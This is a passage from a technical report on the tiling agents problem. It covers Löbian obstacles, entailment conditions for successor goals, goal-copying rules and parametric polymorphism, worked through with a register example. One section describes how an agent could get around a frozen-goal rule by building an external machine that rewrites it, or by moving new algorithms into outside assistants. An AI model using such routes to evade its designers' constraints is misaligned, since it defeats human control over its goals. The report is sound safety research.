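| (f) G, or T₁ is inconsistent | Yes, if T₁ is consistent | No | Refuses | (E) |

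Every refusal happens at the same step, after line 6′. Lines 1′ to 6′ hold for all six goals, including the incompatible one, because they concern only whether the successor will achieve its own goal.

Case (e) is a little too easy. The parent knows the one thing the successor could write, so it has hardly delegated any thinking and doesn't need the verifier. The successor could reason from an inconsistent theory and still do no harm. A better example is a successor whose hardware can only write two numbers that multiply to 12. It can write 1 and 12, 2 and 6, or 3 and 4, in either order, and its goal is still only that they add up to 8. Neither restriction is enough alone, since the hardware allows 3 and 4 and the goal allows 4 and 4, but together they leave only G. The parent can see this without solving anything, because one half of G comes from the hardware and the other half from the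 goal.

Approvals like these depend on the hardware staying the same. If someone later connects the successor to an ordinary keypad, it becomes the successor in (c), and the parent's proof no longer applies to it.

### Which way the implication runs

The parent needs a proof that G′ implies G. This premise is easy to reverse, because one might think a good successor wants everything its parent wants. But requiring a proof that G implies G′ would allow goal (c), which is unsafe, because any two numbers that satisfy G add up to 8, and would rule out goal (b), which is safe.

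A toy model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows how badly a condition in the wrong direction can fail. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. Suppose X always says yes to chocolate, and accepts Y if and only if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".

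This program accepts every loser. Suppose that X accepts Y. If Y is a winner, the implication is true. If Y is a loser, then X is a loser for having accepted it, so the implication is true because its "if" part is false. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if the implication is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the implication, and X accepts Y regardless of what Y says about chocolate.

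A rule in the comments on the post avoids this loop. X accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. The implication now goes from what Y permits to what X permits, as it does in the entailment premise (E). (E) avoids the loop more simply, because it compares two conditions on outcomes and does not mention which successors the parent approves. Approving a bad successor therefore cannot make (E) true.

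### A stronger theory does not rescue a bad goal

The parent in these examples already uses a stronger theory than its successor, so Löb's theorem cannot be what stops it in cases (c) and (d). It has the soundness schema for T₀ and reaches line 6′. In case (c), it concludes in line 6′ that the registers will add up to 8 or both be 0, which is true but not enough.

Strengthening the parent further would not help, because no consistent theory can prove (E) for either goal, however many soundness schemas it contains. Suppose a parent using T₇ or T_ω could prove that any two registers that add up to 8 either multiply to 12 or both hold 0. It could then apply this to 4 and 4 and conclude that 4 × 4 = 12. It can also calculate that 4 × 4 = 16, so its theory would be inconsistent. The same argument works for (d), with 3 + 4 in place of 4 × 4.

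Each difficulty can occur without the other. Löb's theorem blocks some successors whose goals are fine when parent and successor use the same consistent theory T. The parent can still prove (E) for the reworded goal (a) and the stricter goal (b), and (E) is still a tautology for G itself. But the parent now lacks line 2′, so it cannot approve any of these successors by this argument. Of the six, only (e) can still be approved, because the parent can check the single possible action directly, without relying on the successor's proofs.

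### A true implication that the parent cannot prove

In case (f), unlike (c) and (d), nothing is wrong with the successor's goal. Anyone who believes that T₁ is consistent can see that a successor pursuing "G, or T₁ is inconsistent" is pursuing G. But the parent needs a proof in T₁ that the successor's goal implies G.

Suppose the parent could prove the premise in T₁. The premise must hold whatever the registers contain, so it must hold for 3 and 5. The parent can check that these numbers satisfy neither ∅ nor G. For them, the premise means that if T₁ is inconsistent, then something false is true, which is equivalent to T₁ being consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T₁ cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

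Using the successor's design, as the parent did in case (e), does not help here, because the parent cannot rule out the successor's writing 3 and 5 without first ruling out its own inconsistency. If T₁ were inconsistent, there would be a finite proof of a contradiction in T₁, which T₀ is strong enough to check. The successor could then prove that the second half of its goal was true, and its verifier would let through any action. The parent refuses because it cannot exclude this situation, in which the successor really would be free to write anything.

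The parent would build the successor if the successor's goal were instead "G, or T₀ is inconsistent", with T₀ in place of T₁. T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent by using its soundness schema for T₀, so the parent could then prove (E). Similarly, a parent using T₂ could approve the original goal, which refers to T₁. A stronger theory therefore helps with (f), where the implication is true, but could not help with (c), where it is false.

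The successor's theory matters as well as its goal. Suppose that the successor's goal is "G, or PA is inconsistent" and that it reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent if PA is, again by Gödel's theorem. The second half of the goal is an axiom of the theory, so the successor can prove that writing 3 and 5 satisfies its goal. A parent using ZFC can prove that PA is consistent, and therefore that this goal implies G, so it can accept the goal. But the parent has to stop at line 2′, because it cannot accept that everything the successor proves is true.

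Weaver uses the same theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, to make a related point. He builds a system on top of ordinary arithmetic that can express that a sentence is "assertible", meaning that there is a perfect justification for asserting it. He proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because when the system is built on PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

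### What refusal costs

When the entailment premise fails, the parent never proves that building the successor is acceptable, so it does not build it. If the parent's axioms are true, including those about hardware, every successor it approves leads to ∅ or G, so its only mistakes are refusals to build acceptable successors.

Proof-based methods usually make this tradeoff. Moser and colleagues showed that no gate can approve every improvement and nothing else, but they point out that a gate can trivially block all bad updates by rejecting everything, or admit all good ones by accepting everything. The useful compromise is to accept an update only if it comes with a proof of improvement. Their standard example is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility.

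They argue that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements, because a computer can list everything that a fixed theory proves but cannot list all the true improvements. The same reasoning applies to goals, using Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program will ever halt. For any computer program, there is a goal "G, or this program eventually halts". If the program runs forever, this goal coincides with G and is harmless. If the parent could prove (E) for every program that runs forever, anyone could determine whether a given program halts by running it while listing the parent's proofs, until either the program halted or the proof of (E) for it appeared. Turing's result rules this out. The parent must also fail for infinitely many of these programs, because a finite number of exceptions could be stored in a list and the method would still work.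 Goal (f) is therefore one of infinitely many harmless goals that the parent will refuse.

This matters very little for a parent that designs its own successor, because it can drop "or T₁ is inconsistent" and give the successor G as its goal. It matters more when the parent must accept or reject a successor that someone else built, or when the different wording of the goal has some advantage, such as being quicker to check.

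The refusals also differ in how much the parent can learn from them. With goal (c), it can find the counterexample 4 and 4, see that the product is wrong, and add the missing condition, which turns the goal back into G. With goal (f), if T₁ is consistent, there is no counterexample, and the parent will never find a proof either. Unless it reasons about its own theory as Gödel did, it can't tell this goal from one whose proof is merely long.

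## Successors with extra requirements, and the attempt to copy the goal exactly

Goal (b) in the register example was the parent's goal with a condition attached: the registers had to satisfy G, and the first one had to hold 2. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an addition of this kind a barnacle. They consider a parent with goal G whose successor has the goal "G and B", where B can be any requirement at all. (The register examples below are additions to their argument, and so is the reasoning about later generations.)

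The parent may build this successor. Its entailment premise is

(G ∧ B) → (∅ ∨ G)

which is a tautology, because whatever satisfies both G and B satisfies G. The parent can prove it without knowing what B means.

The guarantee on G therefore holds with any barnacle. Every action the successor takes will lead to the null outcome or to G, so it will never lose $1,000. But a barnacle may reduce its chance of earning the $20. In the earlier calculation, the successor gained $2 on average because its suggester found the right numbers one time in ten. Suppose that half of those times it finds 2 and 6, and the other half 6 and 2. If a barnacle requires the first register to hold 2, the verifier blocks half of the good suggestions, and the average gain falls to $1.

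A barnacle can also give the successor something extra to do. If B is "the building has burned down", the successor will look for an action that provably sets the registers correctly and burns down the building. The parent's proof still works because G mentions only the registers, so anyone who cares about the building needs to include its safety in G.

### A goal that nothing satisfies

Now let B be "both registers hold odd numbers". Only 2 and 6 satisfy G, so nothing can satisfy both G and B. An impossible statement implies every statement (the principle of explosion), so the parent can still prove the entailment premise, whatever its own goal is. A parent whose goal is to win at chess could approve a successor whose goal is for 3 times 5 to equal 12, as long as an idle successor left the null outcome.

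The parent can even prove that this successor is useless. Line 6′ now implies that building it leads either to the null outcome or to something impossible, so it leads to the null outcome. The successor will never do anything, except perhaps write 0 in registers that already hold 0. The criterion of action still lets the parent build it, and if the parent does so by rewriting itself, no agent is left to earn the $20.

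A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* noticed a similar problem. Shutting down leads to the null outcome, so an agent that follows this criterion has trouble deciding whether to shut itself down. Yudkowsky replied that an agent whose rule permits it to shut down has a different problem from one that must shut down because it cannot trust its future self. He is right, and the Löbian obstacle concerns only trust, but a criterion that accepts doing nothing still gives the parent no reason to prefer a working successor to a useless one. A further rule could choose among the permitted actions, but in the two-part design the untrusted suggester makes that choice.

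Barnacles are also hard to remove. Each successor applies the criterion using its own goal, so a successor with the goal "G and B" must prove that anything it builds will lead to ∅ or to "G and B". Suppose a parent using T₂ builds a successor that uses T₁ and wants G with 2 in the first register. To build an agent that wants plain G, this successor would have to prove that G implies its own goal, but 6 and 2, in that order, are a counterexample. It can easily add another barnacle, though, such as "the second register holds the smaller number". Each of these barnacles is compatible with G, but together they rule out both orders. Both approvals have valid proofs, yet the third agent in the line can never earn anything.

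The third agent will not undo the damage either, because it would have to prove that the agent it was restoring would achieve the impossible goal or do nothing. Another commenter in the same discussion compared self-modification to taking a newly invented drug that might cure your depression by removing all your desires, including any desire to reverse the effect.

*Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for research, also uses the broader sense of tiling. In this sense, the property "never causes anything but ∅ or G" tiles, at least until the supply of weaker theories runs out, but "has exactly the goal G" does not, because the criterion doesn't require it.

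### What would protect achievement

To protect its chances of success, the parent needs the implication that runs the other way:

(R) G → G′

(R) requires that every outcome the parent counts as a success also counts as one for the successor. Goal (b) violates (R), since 6 and 2 satisfy G but not G′. This may be harmless, because the successor can still write 2 and 6. But if its hardware can only put the larger number first, a successor with goal G would write 6 and 2, while one with goal (b) would do nothing. A parent that knows the hardware well may not need (R), but one that knows only the verifier's design needs it to be sure that the new goal has not ruled out the only available way to succeed.

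Together, (E) and (R) make "∅ or G" and "∅ or G′" true of exactly the same outcomes, so the two goals can differ only on the null outcome, which both agents accept. This rules out harmful barnacles and impossible goals but still allows goal (a), which restates G using the sum of the squares.

Even so, equivalence does not guarantee that the successor will act. Suppose the parent uses T₁, the successor uses T₀, and the successor's goal is "the registers satisfy G, and T₀ is consistent". The parent can prove that T₀ is consistent, so it can prove both (E) and (R). But the successor would have to prove T₀ consistent before it could write 2 and 6, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot do this unless T₀ is inconsistent. It therefore never acts, even though its parent can prove that its goal is equivalent to G.

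The parent could avoid this case by requiring a proof of (R) in the successor's theory as well as in its own. The successor could then add a step to any proof that an action leads to ∅ or G, turning it into a proof that the action leads to ∅ or G′. That removes the logical barrier, but the suggester still has to find the right numbers and a proof. A successor whose suggester can't do this will also earn nothing, even if it has a perfect copy of the parent's goal.

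### Copying the goal word for word

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider and reject a simple way to keep a successor's goal equivalent to its parent's, which is to copy the goal exactly. The designers would add a rule that any new version of the agent's code must contain the same goal, character for character. This would keep out any extra requirements. It would also block some harmless rewordings, but that seems a minor drawback.

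Their objection begins with the code that interprets the goal. This code turns the text "the registers multiply to 12" into a test, so if the code changes, the goal changes too. Suppose the agent replaces the verifier's multiplication routine with a faster one that returns 12 for every product above 12. The text of the goal stays the same, but 3 and 5 now pass, because they add up to 8 and the routine gives their product as 12. The successor writes them and loses $1,000. A parent that only compared the texts would have missed this mistake, which it would have caught if it had to prove the criterion of action.

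So the rule must also freeze the multiplication routine and anything it depends on. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky writes that a faulty change could be catastrophic in, for example, code that affects how an agent represents or interprets its goals. But the agent may also have good reason to improve that code.

The commenter who proposed an unchangeable top-level goal also wanted the agent's algorithms for thinking and making decisions to be unchangeable, so that only its database of beliefs could change. The commenter saw this as protection against the agent's own stupidity. For example, if the agent came to believe that it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, it would be unable to do so. The commenter admitted that the same restrictions might stop the agent from becoming really smart, and hoped that the goal would keep its meaning however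 the beliefs developed.

The weak point of this design is the hope that the copied goal will keep its meaning under a new interpreter. The parent could try to prove that it will, but that would amount to proving that the old and new goals are equivalent. Copying the text exactly helps little without such a proof and is unnecessary with one.

Freezing the interpreter is more attractive when the interpreter is small. For the registers, it only needs to add, multiply and check proofs, so the designers could freeze all of it and still let the suggester improve without limit. The objection to freezing it is much stronger when the goal concerns something the agent must learn to recognize, because the interpreter then includes much of what the agent knows.

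### Different rules for inside and outside

A copying rule applies only to changes the agent makes to itself, since an action such as writing 2 in a register produces nothing that contains a goal. The agent therefore needs one test for internal actions, which change its own code, and another for external actions, which change the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a split criterion of this kind, which has an attraction of its own. Let ψ(a) mean that action a passes the agent's test. In the notation used here, the test is:

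- for an external action, a → (∅ ∨ G)
- for an internal action, a → ∀b [b → □ψ(b)]

The agent judges an external action by its result. It judges a change to its own code by whether the new version will act only on a proof that its action passes the same test. This condition resembles line 1 of the seven-line proof, and the agent can stop there. It never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable, so it does not need the soundness schema, and the Löbian obstacle does not arise for self-modification.

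The agent could not use the internal test for every action. If it did, T could show that a proof that all actions pass would imply that they do. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that all actions pass, including writing 3 and 5. The program that said yes to chocolate accepted every loser for much the same reason. The external test prevents this by making the agent's approval depend on what happens to the registers, so the split criterion works only if the agent can distinguish internal actions from external ones.

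Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that this violates what they call the naturalistic principle. An agent is made of the same stuff as the rest of the world, and it should judge changes to itself the same way it judges any other action. The original criterion of action follows this principle because it treats *build* like any other action.

Suppose the agent has written an improved program that uses the agent's own theory, and there are two identical chips, one of which is running the agent. The agent can approve installing the program on its own chip, because that is an internal action. Installing it on the other chip is an external action, so the agent has to prove that the result will be ∅ or G, and the Löbian obstacle prevents that proof. The split is odd because the agent trusts the program on one chip and not on the other, although the program would do the same thing on both.

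An earlier proposal by the commenter Wei Dai, mentioned in the 2013 discussion, had this fault. He suggested a program that contains a description of itself and uses it to decide which successors to approve. Yudkowsky pointed out that the proposal obeyed the Vingean principle but broke the naturalistic one, because it had separate forms for modifying itself and for acting.

### Building machinery outside

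The difference between the tests also gives the agent a way around the copying rule. It can build a machine across the room that rewrites the agent's code. Building the machine is an external action, so the agent needs only a proof that the result will be ∅ or G. Such a proof is available if the rewritten agent uses a weaker theory and has the goal "G and B". The extra requirement B then returns without any internal change that the copying rule could block.

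Omohundro (2008) had already described why an agent might do this. If its designers give it a revulsion to changing its own machine code, some changes would still help it meet its goals, so it has a reason to look for ways to get the benefits without triggering the revulsion. It might build improved versions of itself as separate systems, or put the new algorithms into external assistants that it calls on when needed.

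This is a good objection if the copying rule is supposed to keep the goal exactly the same. It is weaker if the agent only has to be safe, because the external test still requires ∅ or G. The machine across the room can add a barnacle, but it cannot give the agent goal (c), which requires only that the registers add up to 8, unless something else rules out the bad settings. The objection also assumes that the agent can build such a machine, which it could not do if it could write only to two registers and its own memory.

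If the designers tried to close the gap by applying the copying rule to everything the agent builds, the agent would have to put a copy of G even in a screwdriver. They would have to exempt tools but not agents, so they would need a definition that distinguishes the two.

### What counts as the agent

The copying rule already depends on a definition of the agent's "self". That definition must determine whether the self includes a second processor the agent plugs in, a computer it rents in another city, or a file of notes it later follows as instructions. If the definition is too narrow, the agent can put a new goal just outside the self, and if it is too broad, the rule forbids ordinary actions.

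Several commenters on the draft disagreed about what self-modification is. One said that any agent that takes in information is modifying itself all the time. Another wanted to separate changes in memory from changes in the rules of operation. On this view, a calculator that stores a number has not modified itself, and neither has a game of Tetris that displays a new block. The commenter illustrated the distinction with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that follows a fixed table of rules while it reads and writes symbols on a tape.

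A third commenter objected that an agent could leave its goal untouched in frozen code while doing all its thinking in a simulated agent with a different goal. Similarly, a universal Turing machine has fixed rules but can imitate any machine described on its tape, including one that changes its own rules.

The designers have a partial answer. If every action has to pass through the frozen verifier, the simulated agent's goal does not matter, because the agent can only suggest actions and the verifier blocks any that lack a proof of ∅ or G. The designers can then ask what stands between the agent's thinking and its actions, which is more tractable than asking what the agent is. But this answer covers only actions that the verifier controls. If the agent builds a machine with its own motors, that machine's actions need not pass through the verifier.

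### Does the agent need so much freedom?

In the same discussion, the mathematician Jonah Sinick questioned whether anyone needs a general rule for self-modification. He expected an AI to replace whole modules, one at a time. He compared the paper's chain of agents to lengthening your arms by grafting on slivers of tissue, when you could grow a new pair in a laboratory and attach them.

Yudkowsky replied that he would rather not need a special case for small changes. With the same test for all changes, a small change would require the agent to recheck only a small part of the proof. He wanted the agent to be as free as possible to modify itself while still knowing that it was sane and stable.

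Sinick answered that an agent does not have to be as free as possible, as long as it starts with good goals and keeps them fairly stable, as people can generally do if they are determined to. If this made the agent less capable, Sinick added, a limited AI could help work out how a freer one should modify itself. Yudkowsky replied that people do not modify themselves billions of times in sequence, so their example does not show that human-quality reasoning is reliable enough for an agent that does.

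Sinick's argument reasonably defends hard-wiring for an agent that rarely rewrites itself and can build little. Its designers could freeze a small verifier, check each new module themselves and accept the lost improvements. Hard-wiring does not help with an agent that can build other agents, because that agent can leave its own frozen code alone and put the changes in something it builds. Demski and colleagues stipulate that no modification touches the goal, but an engineer would have to find a way to enforce this.

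## Extending the proof to an unlimited chain of successors

The copying rule was an attempt to fix the goal of every later version in advance. The criterion of action is a much weaker requirement, since each parent checks only its immediate successor. An agent that rewrites itself a million times therefore relies on a million separate checks, and nobody knows at the first check what the last version will look like. Induction over the generations shows that these checks are enough, provided each one is reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give every generation the same G. The version below extends their argument by letting the goals differ.

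### The induction

Number the agents from 0, so that agent 0 is the founder, and let Gₙ be the goal predicate of agent n. Each agent applies the criterion of action with its own goal. Assume for now that whatever these agents prove is true. The induction carries this claim from one generation to the next:

Whatever agent n does leads to ∅ or G₀.

For the founder, this is simply its criterion of action. For agent 1, the criterion yields only ∅ or G₁. But the founder had to prove the entailment premise before it could build agent 1, so ∅ or G₁ leads to ∅ or G₀. In general (setting aside approvals that depend on the hardware), agent n can build agent n + 1 only if it can prove the link

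Gₙ₊₁ → (∅ ∨ Gₙ)

These links can be chained. Suppose an outcome satisfies G₂. By the link between agents 2 and 1, it either is ∅ or satisfies G₁. If it satisfies G₁, then by the link between agents 1 and 0, it either is ∅ or satisfies G₀. So any outcome that satisfies G₂ either is ∅ or satisfies G₀, and we can conclude this without comparing the two goals directly. Adding one link per generation extends the conclusion to G₃ and to any later goal in the chain.

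In the register example, suppose the founder has the usual goal G. Agent 1 wants the registers to add up to 8 and their squares to add up to 40, and agent 2 wants 2 in the first register and 6 in the second. Agent 1 can approve agent 2 by checking that 2 + 6 = 8 and 4 + 36 = 40, without multiplying the two registers together. Their product will still be 12, because the founder's algebra covered every pair of numbers that agent 1 would accept.

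If one link is missing, the guarantee ends there for all later generations, however careful they are. Suppose that a fault, like the damage to the Mars rover's computer, leaves agent 1 wanting only that the registers add up to 8. It can now correctly approve an agent 2 that wants both registers to hold 4. Agent 2 can correctly approve an agent 3 with the same goal, and any of them that succeeds will lose $1,000. A later agent might happen to want 2 and 6, but its parent's check would have let 4 and 4 through just as readily. (With goal predicates, a link either holds or fails. Agents that maximize expected utility can also lose a little at each step.)

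### What the founder needs to know

The founder does not need to know G₂, or anything else about the agents after agent 1. It proves that every action of agent 1 leads to ∅ or G₁. Building agent 2 is one of those actions, so the proof already covers it, along with everything agent 2 then does. Agent 1 may choose G₂ long after the founder has gone, because of discoveries the founder could not have predicted. The founder only needs to know that agent 1 will not act on its choice without a proof.

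This works because ∅ and G describe the final outcome. Suppose the founder's goal were instead for the registers to satisfy G at noon. Agent 1 could write 2 and 6 in the morning and then, in the afternoon, build an agent that writes 3 and 5. Nothing that happens in the afternoon can make the founder's goal false, because the goal constrains later descendants only at the times it covers.

### What an identical goal saves

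If every agent has the goal G, every link is the tautology G → (∅ ∨ G). The founder can pass down its proof with the rest of its code, so one proof about goals is enough for any number of rewrites. If the goals vary freely, each link is a new theorem that some agent has to prove before it can build its successor.

In a middle case, the goals vary according to a pattern. For example, let Gₙ be "the registers satisfy G by tick 1,000 − n", where a tick is one unit of time. A single proof covers every link, because whatever happens by one tick has also happened by the next. Each agent only has to put a new number into the formula, although this pattern runs out of time after 1,000 generations. If the goals follow no such pattern, a single proof would have to cover all goals as quoted sentences, and the agents would need a truth predicate to state that a quoted goal is true.

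A shared goal therefore saves work but is not necessary for the induction, which relies on the assumption that whatever the agents prove is true. Each parent has to establish this about its successor. Agents using the theories T₇ down to T₀ can do this only seven times, so an unlimited chain needs theories that do not run out.

### A theory that an agent can pass on unchanged

Benja Fallenstein, one of the two authors of the 2014 proof, found a theory that every generation can use. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present it under the name *parametric polymorphism*. The theory, Tκ, is PA with an extra symbol, κ, for a whole number whose value the axioms leave open. It also has an axiom for every formula φ:

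κ > 0 → (□φ → φ*)

Here □ refers to proofs in Tκ itself, and φ* is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, if Tκ proves that the registers will be safe for κ ticks, and κ is above 0, then they will be safe for κ − 1 ticks. An agent that uses Tκ can trust proofs in its own theory, but κ drops by 1 each time it does.

The axioms are true whatever whole number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true because their condition, that κ is above 0, fails. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is 4. Then everything Tκ proves is true when κ is 4, which is what the new axioms require when κ is 5. The same step leads from 5 to 6, and so on. Löb's theorem causes no problem here because Tκ proves the soundness schema only on the condition that κ is above 0, and it cannot prove that condition, since its axioms also hold when κ is 0.

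The agents need a matching criterion of action. An agent that acts at tick t must have a proof in Tκ that its action keeps the world safe until tick t + κ. For the registers, "safe until tick s" can mean that at every tick up to s, the registers either both hold 0 or satisfy G. (The registers and the numbers that follow are additions to the construction.)

Suppose the founder acts at tick 10 and κ is 5. The founder must prove that building agent 1 keeps the registers safe until tick 15. Agent 1 will act at tick 11 under the same criterion, so it will do nothing without a proof of "safe until tick 11 + κ", which is tick 16. The axiom lets the founder use this formula only with κ − 1 in place of κ, so the founder can conclude only that the registers are safe until tick 11 + 4 = 15. This is still enough, because the tick lost by trusting the successor's proof is offset by the successor acting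 one tick later.

The same happens with every later generation:

| Agent | Acts at tick | Value of κ in the founder's reading | Safe until tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Agent 1 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Agent 2 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Agent 3 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Agent 4 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Agent 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

If κ is 0, the founder cannot use the axiom, but then it only has to show that the registers are safe until tick 10. Tick 10 is the present, so the founder can check that directly.

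The founder's proof establishes "safe until tick 10 + κ" for every value of κ, not just 5, so the guarantee extends past tick 15. Anyone who accepts the axioms can take κ to be a thousand or a billion. The registers are therefore safe at every future tick, however many rewrites take place.

The proof works only if each rewrite takes at least one tick. If agent 1 also acted at tick 10, the founder would learn only that the registers were safe until tick 10 + 4 = 14, one tick less than it needs.

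For the same reason, an exact copy of the goal can fail. The shared criterion works because t means the time at which the agent using it acts. Suppose the founder's goal instead uses a fixed tick, as in "safe until tick 10 + κ". If agent 1 copies this goal word for word, the founder again learns only that the registers are safe until tick 14, so it has to refuse. It can approve an agent with the stricter goal "safe until tick 11 + κ". In this setting, the entailment premise requires that the successor's goal, with κ − 1 in place of κ, implies the parent's goal, which identical wording does not ensure.

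The criterion suits goals of keeping something safe better than goals of achieving something. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button by tick t + κ. If κ is 0, someone has to press it now. The agent can't rule out that κ is 0, so it can never prove that waiting is acceptable. It therefore presses the button itself, which avoids the procrastination paradox, but it can't leave the job to a successor even when the successor is much better placed to do it.

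### An endless sequence of theories

The agents could also change theories at every step, as long as the sequence of theories never ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a sequence in which each theory proves the whole soundness schema for the next one. These theories are consistent, but Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they are unsound. For example, they prove that standard set theory is inconsistent.

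This flaw is hard to avoid. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reports a theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh that no computer program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Soundness is stronger than 2-consistency, so a theory that proves the whole soundness schema for the next one also proves its 2-consistency. An endless chain of programs that each write the next produces its theories by computation, so if every theory proves the soundness schema for the next, the theories can't all be sound.

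Paul Christiano and Fallenstein therefore settled for less trust. Their theories, written here as U₀, U₁, U₂, ... to distinguish them from the earlier series, have higher numbers for later generations. Each Uₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, no number codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. For any particular n, PA can prove by direct computation that n does not code one, so Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. The founder can use U₀, agent 1 can use U₁, and so on without end.

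Each theory's definition refers to the next theory, so the definitions look circular. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence has the same kind of definition, and despite this apparent circularity, exactly one sequence of theories fits it. Stiennon (2013) writes up the proof, by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

The odd condition about ZFC stops U₀ from proving its own consistency. Without it, U₀ could prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁, so a contradiction in U₀ would also appear in U₁. Since U₀ proves that U₁ is consistent, it would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. With the condition, this argument fails because PA can check the condition for each number separately but cannot prove it for all numbers at once.

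Fallenstein's proof that the theories are consistent starts by assuming that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n codes a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axiom of Uₙ has a false condition, which PA can verify, so Uₙ proves no more than PA. The theory before it amounts to PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on back to U₀. ZFC can prove that all of these are consistent, so it proves that at least one of ZFC and U₀ is consistent. If U₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem is possible only if ZFC is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, U₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, since a contradiction in any of them would produce one in the theory before it, and so their axioms are all true.

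The theories get weaker, since Uₙ proves everything Uₙ₊₁ proves and also that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, but they all contain PA. Fallenstein adds that logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and a sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever. So from some point on, all the theories have the same strength by this measure. An agent that starts there can rewrite itself indefinitely without the kind of loss that the hydra game illustrates.

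### Which goals the theories can pass on

Uₙ proves only that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is much weaker than the soundness schema. But consistency is enough for statements of the form "for all ℓ, ψ", such as "at every tick ℓ, the registers are safe", where ψ is decidable, meaning that a computer can determine whether it is true of any given ℓ. If such a statement is false, Uₙ₊₁ can disprove it by checking a counterexample, so Uₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent if it also proved the statement. Since Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that any statement of this form that Uₙ₊₁ proves is true.

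The agents therefore need goals of this form. Fallenstein gives the example of not destroying the world, assuming that the world is computable and that only a limited amount of computation can happen before any given tick. The goal "someone eventually presses the button" does not have this form. If nobody has pressed the button by tick 1,000, someone may still press it later, so no single tick disproves the statement, and a parent cannot rely on a successor's proof of it.

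The restriction applies to the successor's goal, because line 2′ of the proof concerns what the successor proves. The parent's goal can have any form. (This point and the next example extend the published argument.) Suppose the founder wants someone to press the button eventually. It can build a successor whose goal is for someone to press the button before tick 1,000. A computer can check whether this has happened, so the founder can trust the successor's proofs about it, and pressing the button before tick 1,000 implies pressing it eventually. The founder can therefore approve this successor, whose goal is stricter than its own, although it would have to refuse one with an exact copy of its goal.

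Other goals only need to be restated. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that adds up its utility over an endless future, giving later ticks less weight. The agent has to show that a new action earns at least as much in total as its fallback action. Both totals are infinite sums, which no computer can add up term by term, so Fallenstein and Soares replace the comparison with an equivalent claim: for all T and T′, what the new action earns up to tick T, plus the most it could earn afterwards, is at least what the fallback earns up to tick T′.

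If the new action is worse, a finite calculation is now enough to show it. For instance, suppose the ticks have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utility at each tick lies between 0 and 1. The new action earns 1 at the first tick and nothing afterwards, while the fallback earns 1 at every tick. After two ticks, the new action's weighted total is 1/2 and can grow by at most 1/4, so it cannot exceed 3/4. After three ticks, the fallback's total is already 7/8. The rewritten goal has the form "for all ..., ψ", as long as the weights, their sum and the utilities are fractions that a computer can calculate.

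Łełyk and Walsh rank theories by the kinds of statements the theories are never wrong about, which makes it possible to say how far one can relax the restriction. The following table shows this report's own application of their ranking to an endless row of registers. The last column shows whether a computer program can list an endless sequence of theories in which each theory is right about all statements of the given form and proves that the next one is too.

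| Form of statement | Example | Endless sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| For all k, ψ | No register ever holds a wrong number | Yes |
| For all k there is an ℓ such that ψ | Every register holds the right number at some tick | Yes |
| For all k there is an ℓ such that, for all m, ψ | Every register eventually gets the right number and keeps it | No |

The theories in the middle row would let a parent accept a successor's proof that someone will eventually press the button. Agents using these theories could not all keep waiting forever, provided a computer can check whether anyone has pressed the button by a given tick. Each agent waits only if it has proved that someone will press the button later. If every agent waited, what they had proved would be false, but these theories never prove false statements of this kind.

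The last row corresponds to 2-consistency. It rules out blanket trust in statements of that form, though a parent may still be able to trust proofs of a particular one. A parent can also choose a simpler goal that implies its own. For example, "register k holds the right number at every tick from 1,000 + k onwards" has the form in the first row and implies the goal in the last row.

A single proof in PA can establish every link between goals when the goals follow a pattern or are all the same, but no such proof exists for the theories. Łełyk and Walsh cite a result of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay on sequences of consistent theories that extend PA. A program can list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. But PA cannot prove, for any sequence of consistent extensions of PA that a program can list, the general statement that every theory in it proves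 the next consistent. Each agent can therefore check its own link, but agents that reason in PA cannot prove that the links will continue forever. Designers who accept that ZFC is consistent can carry out that part of the induction from outside.

### Weaver's layers of assertibility

Weaver calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but says "they have a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable. His own solution has the same flavour. All his agents use the same formal system, and only the criterion of action changes from one agent to the next.

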